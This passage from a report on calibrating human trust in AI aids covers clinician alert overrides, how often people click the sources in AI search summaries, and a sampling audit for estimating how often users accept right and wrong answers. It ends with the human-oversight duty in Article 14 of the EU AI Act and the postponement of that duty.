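| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |

Doctors overrode all three kinds of alert about equally often. They were nearly always right to override allergy alerts, but most of their overrides of kidney function alerts were unjustified. An evaluator who tried to reduce overrides for every kind of alert would push doctors to follow allergy alerts they had good reason to ignore.

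Judgments of individual overrides are fairly consistent within each study, with kappas between 0.79 and 0.97. Comparing studies is harder because each used its own criteria. For drug-interaction alerts, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. It is also unclear how much harm the unjustified overrides do, because only five of the studies reviewed by O'Sullivan and colleagues measured clinical outcomes.

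Not every unjustified override comes from under-trust. Another explanation often given is alert fatigue, in which too many irrelevant alerts lead clinicians to dismiss even the important ones. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* that fatigue should produce similar override rates for every kind of alert. In the study by Nanji and colleagues, the rates ranged from 24.4% to 85%, and only 12% of overrides of drug-interaction alerts were appropriate. Doctors may have underestimated drug-interaction alerts in particular. If so, showing the severity of an interaction more clearly might help more than reducing the number of alerts. Evaluators rarely have the data to tell, since only three of the 22 systematic reviews that Ray and colleagues examined reported whether overrides were appropriate.

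### Whether people open the evidence

Outside hospitals, the best-known field data show whether people look at the evidence at all. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing records that 900 US adults agreed to share for March 2025. When a page had an AI summary, people clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%. They clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

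The true rate for summary links may be slightly higher, because Pew Research Center counted only the first three links in each summary. It also repeated the searches in April to see which had produced summaries, and some results may have changed by then. Google has since upgraded the model behind the summaries. Still, 1% is far below the rates in laboratory studies, where people checked roughly 10% to 28% of answers that came with sources.

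How often people open the sources limits how many errors they can catch by using them. Suppose an aid gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and users can discover an error only by opening a source. If they open sources for 1% of the answers, they will catch at most 10 errors and accept at least 90.

An evaluator can't tell from the rate at which people open sources whether their trust is calibrated. Someone looking up a film's running time has little reason to check it, and the physicians who used CORA examined every citation yet still accepted wrong answers. It also matters which answers people check. Suppose two groups each open sources for 50 of 1,000 answers, 100 of which are wrong. The first group picks answers at random and checks about five of the wrong ones, while the second picks answers that look doubtful and checks 30 of the wrong ones. Both have an opening rate of 5%, but the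 second group opens sources for 30% of wrong answers and about 2% of right ones. An evaluator has to know which answers were wrong to see this difference.

### A monitoring procedure

Records of what users accept have the same gap. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. The clinicians had seen the list, so this shows how often they agreed with the AI, not how often either was right. To find that out, someone has to audit a sample of the answers:

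1. Record each answer, the evidence shown, the version of the aid, the kind of case and whether the user accepted the answer.
2. At regular intervals, draw one random sample of accepted answers and another of rejected ones.
3. Ask reviewers to decide whether each answer was right, using evidence from outside the display. They shouldn't know what the user decided.
4. Scale each sample up to the full number of accepted or rejected answers, and estimate how often users accept right answers (*H*) and wrong ones (*F*). Do this for each kind of case if the samples are large enough.
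5. Repeat the audit after every update to the model, the document collection or the display.
6. Compare the results with a baseline from the first months of use, and investigate any lasting change.

An audit has to include accepted answers to detect over-trust and rejected answers to detect under-trust. Ray and colleagues propose a similar comparison for alerts, but have not yet tested it. They would measure fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes.

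Suppose a newsroom's aid gives 10,000 answers in a quarter, of which journalists accept 9,000 and reject 1,000. Reviewers check 450 accepted answers and find 20 wrong, which implies about 400 wrong answers among the 9,000. They check 200 rejected answers and find 120 wrong, which implies about 600 among the 1,000. That makes about 1,000 wrong answers, of which journalists accepted 400, so *F* is 40%. They accepted 8,600 of the 9,000 right answers, so *H* is 95.6%.

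The estimate of *F* is rough because it depends heavily on those 20 errors. The true figure could plausibly be between 30% and 50%, so a small difference from one quarter to the next is weak evidence of a real change.

Auditing alone can't show whether a new display caused a change, because the users or their cases may have changed at the same time. To find out, the developers can keep showing the old display to a random group of users for a few weeks after introducing the new one, and audit both groups.

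### When overrides stay at 10%

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that clinicians overrode one genetic alert about painkillers 34% to 40% of the time in each year from 2020 to 2024. Such a rate could stay level even if the overrides themselves became much better or worse. It can also hide differences between groups of users, as emergency clinicians overrode 4% of these alerts and rheumatologists 57%.

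In the newsroom example, journalists override 10% of the aid's answers, and 60% of those overrides are justified because the answer is wrong. A year later they still override 10%, but only 30% of the overrides are justified. This drop has at least two possible explanations.

| | First quarter | A year later, if the aid has improved | A year later, if the aid is unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers overridden | 10% | 10% | 10% |
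| Overrides that were justified | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Aid's reliability | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted, per 10,000 answers | 400 | 200 | 700 |
| Right answers accepted (*H*) | 95.6% | 92.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong answers accepted (*F*) | 40% | 40% | 70% |
| Discrimination (*d′*) | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

If the aid has improved, it makes half as many errors, and journalists still catch 60% of them. But they now reject 700 right answers instead of 400, perhaps out of habit. Their under-trust has grown, and telling them about the aid's better record might help.

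If the aid is unchanged, journalists have become much worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. They accept 700 wrong answers instead of 400 and also reject more right ones. Encouraging them to override the aid less would then lead them to accept even more wrong answers. The newsroom should look for something that has made wrong answers harder to spot, such as a new display that puts equally persuasive documents beside right and wrong answers.

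Looking at overrides alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. Auditing accepted answers can distinguish them, but it is expensive. Detecting the fall from 60% to 30% in the share of overrides that are justified takes about 40 audited overrides in each period. Detecting a rise in errors among accepted answers from 4.4% to 7.8%, as in the last column, takes about 810 audited answers in each period. A newsroom with less money could audit a small sample of overrides every month and a large sample of accepted answers only when the override audit shows a change. This would miss any growth in over-trust that didn't show up in the override audit, so the newsroom should still audit accepted answers occasionally.

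### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output.

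This duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to the leasing industry body Leaseurope, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products. The National Law Review lists AI for employment, education and credit assessment in the first group and medical devices in the second. A search engine or a newsroom's fact-checking aid would not normally count as high-risk.

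Many existing systems may remain exempt from the duty for longer. The amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, covers systems already on the market when the rules start only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

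The 2024 wording of Article 14 mentions over-reliance but not under-trust or the harm of rejecting right answers. Its requirements on understanding a system and interpreting its output could still help people accept right answers. A provider who responded to the passage on automation bias with constant warnings could leave users more suspicious and no better at spotting errors.

Awareness of automation bias is also a modest goal. The physicians in the 2025 trial had completed a course on evaluating AI critically, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. Article 14 sets no target for how many wrong answers people should catch or how many right ones they should accept, so a hospital checking whether its doctors' oversight works would still have to measure both.
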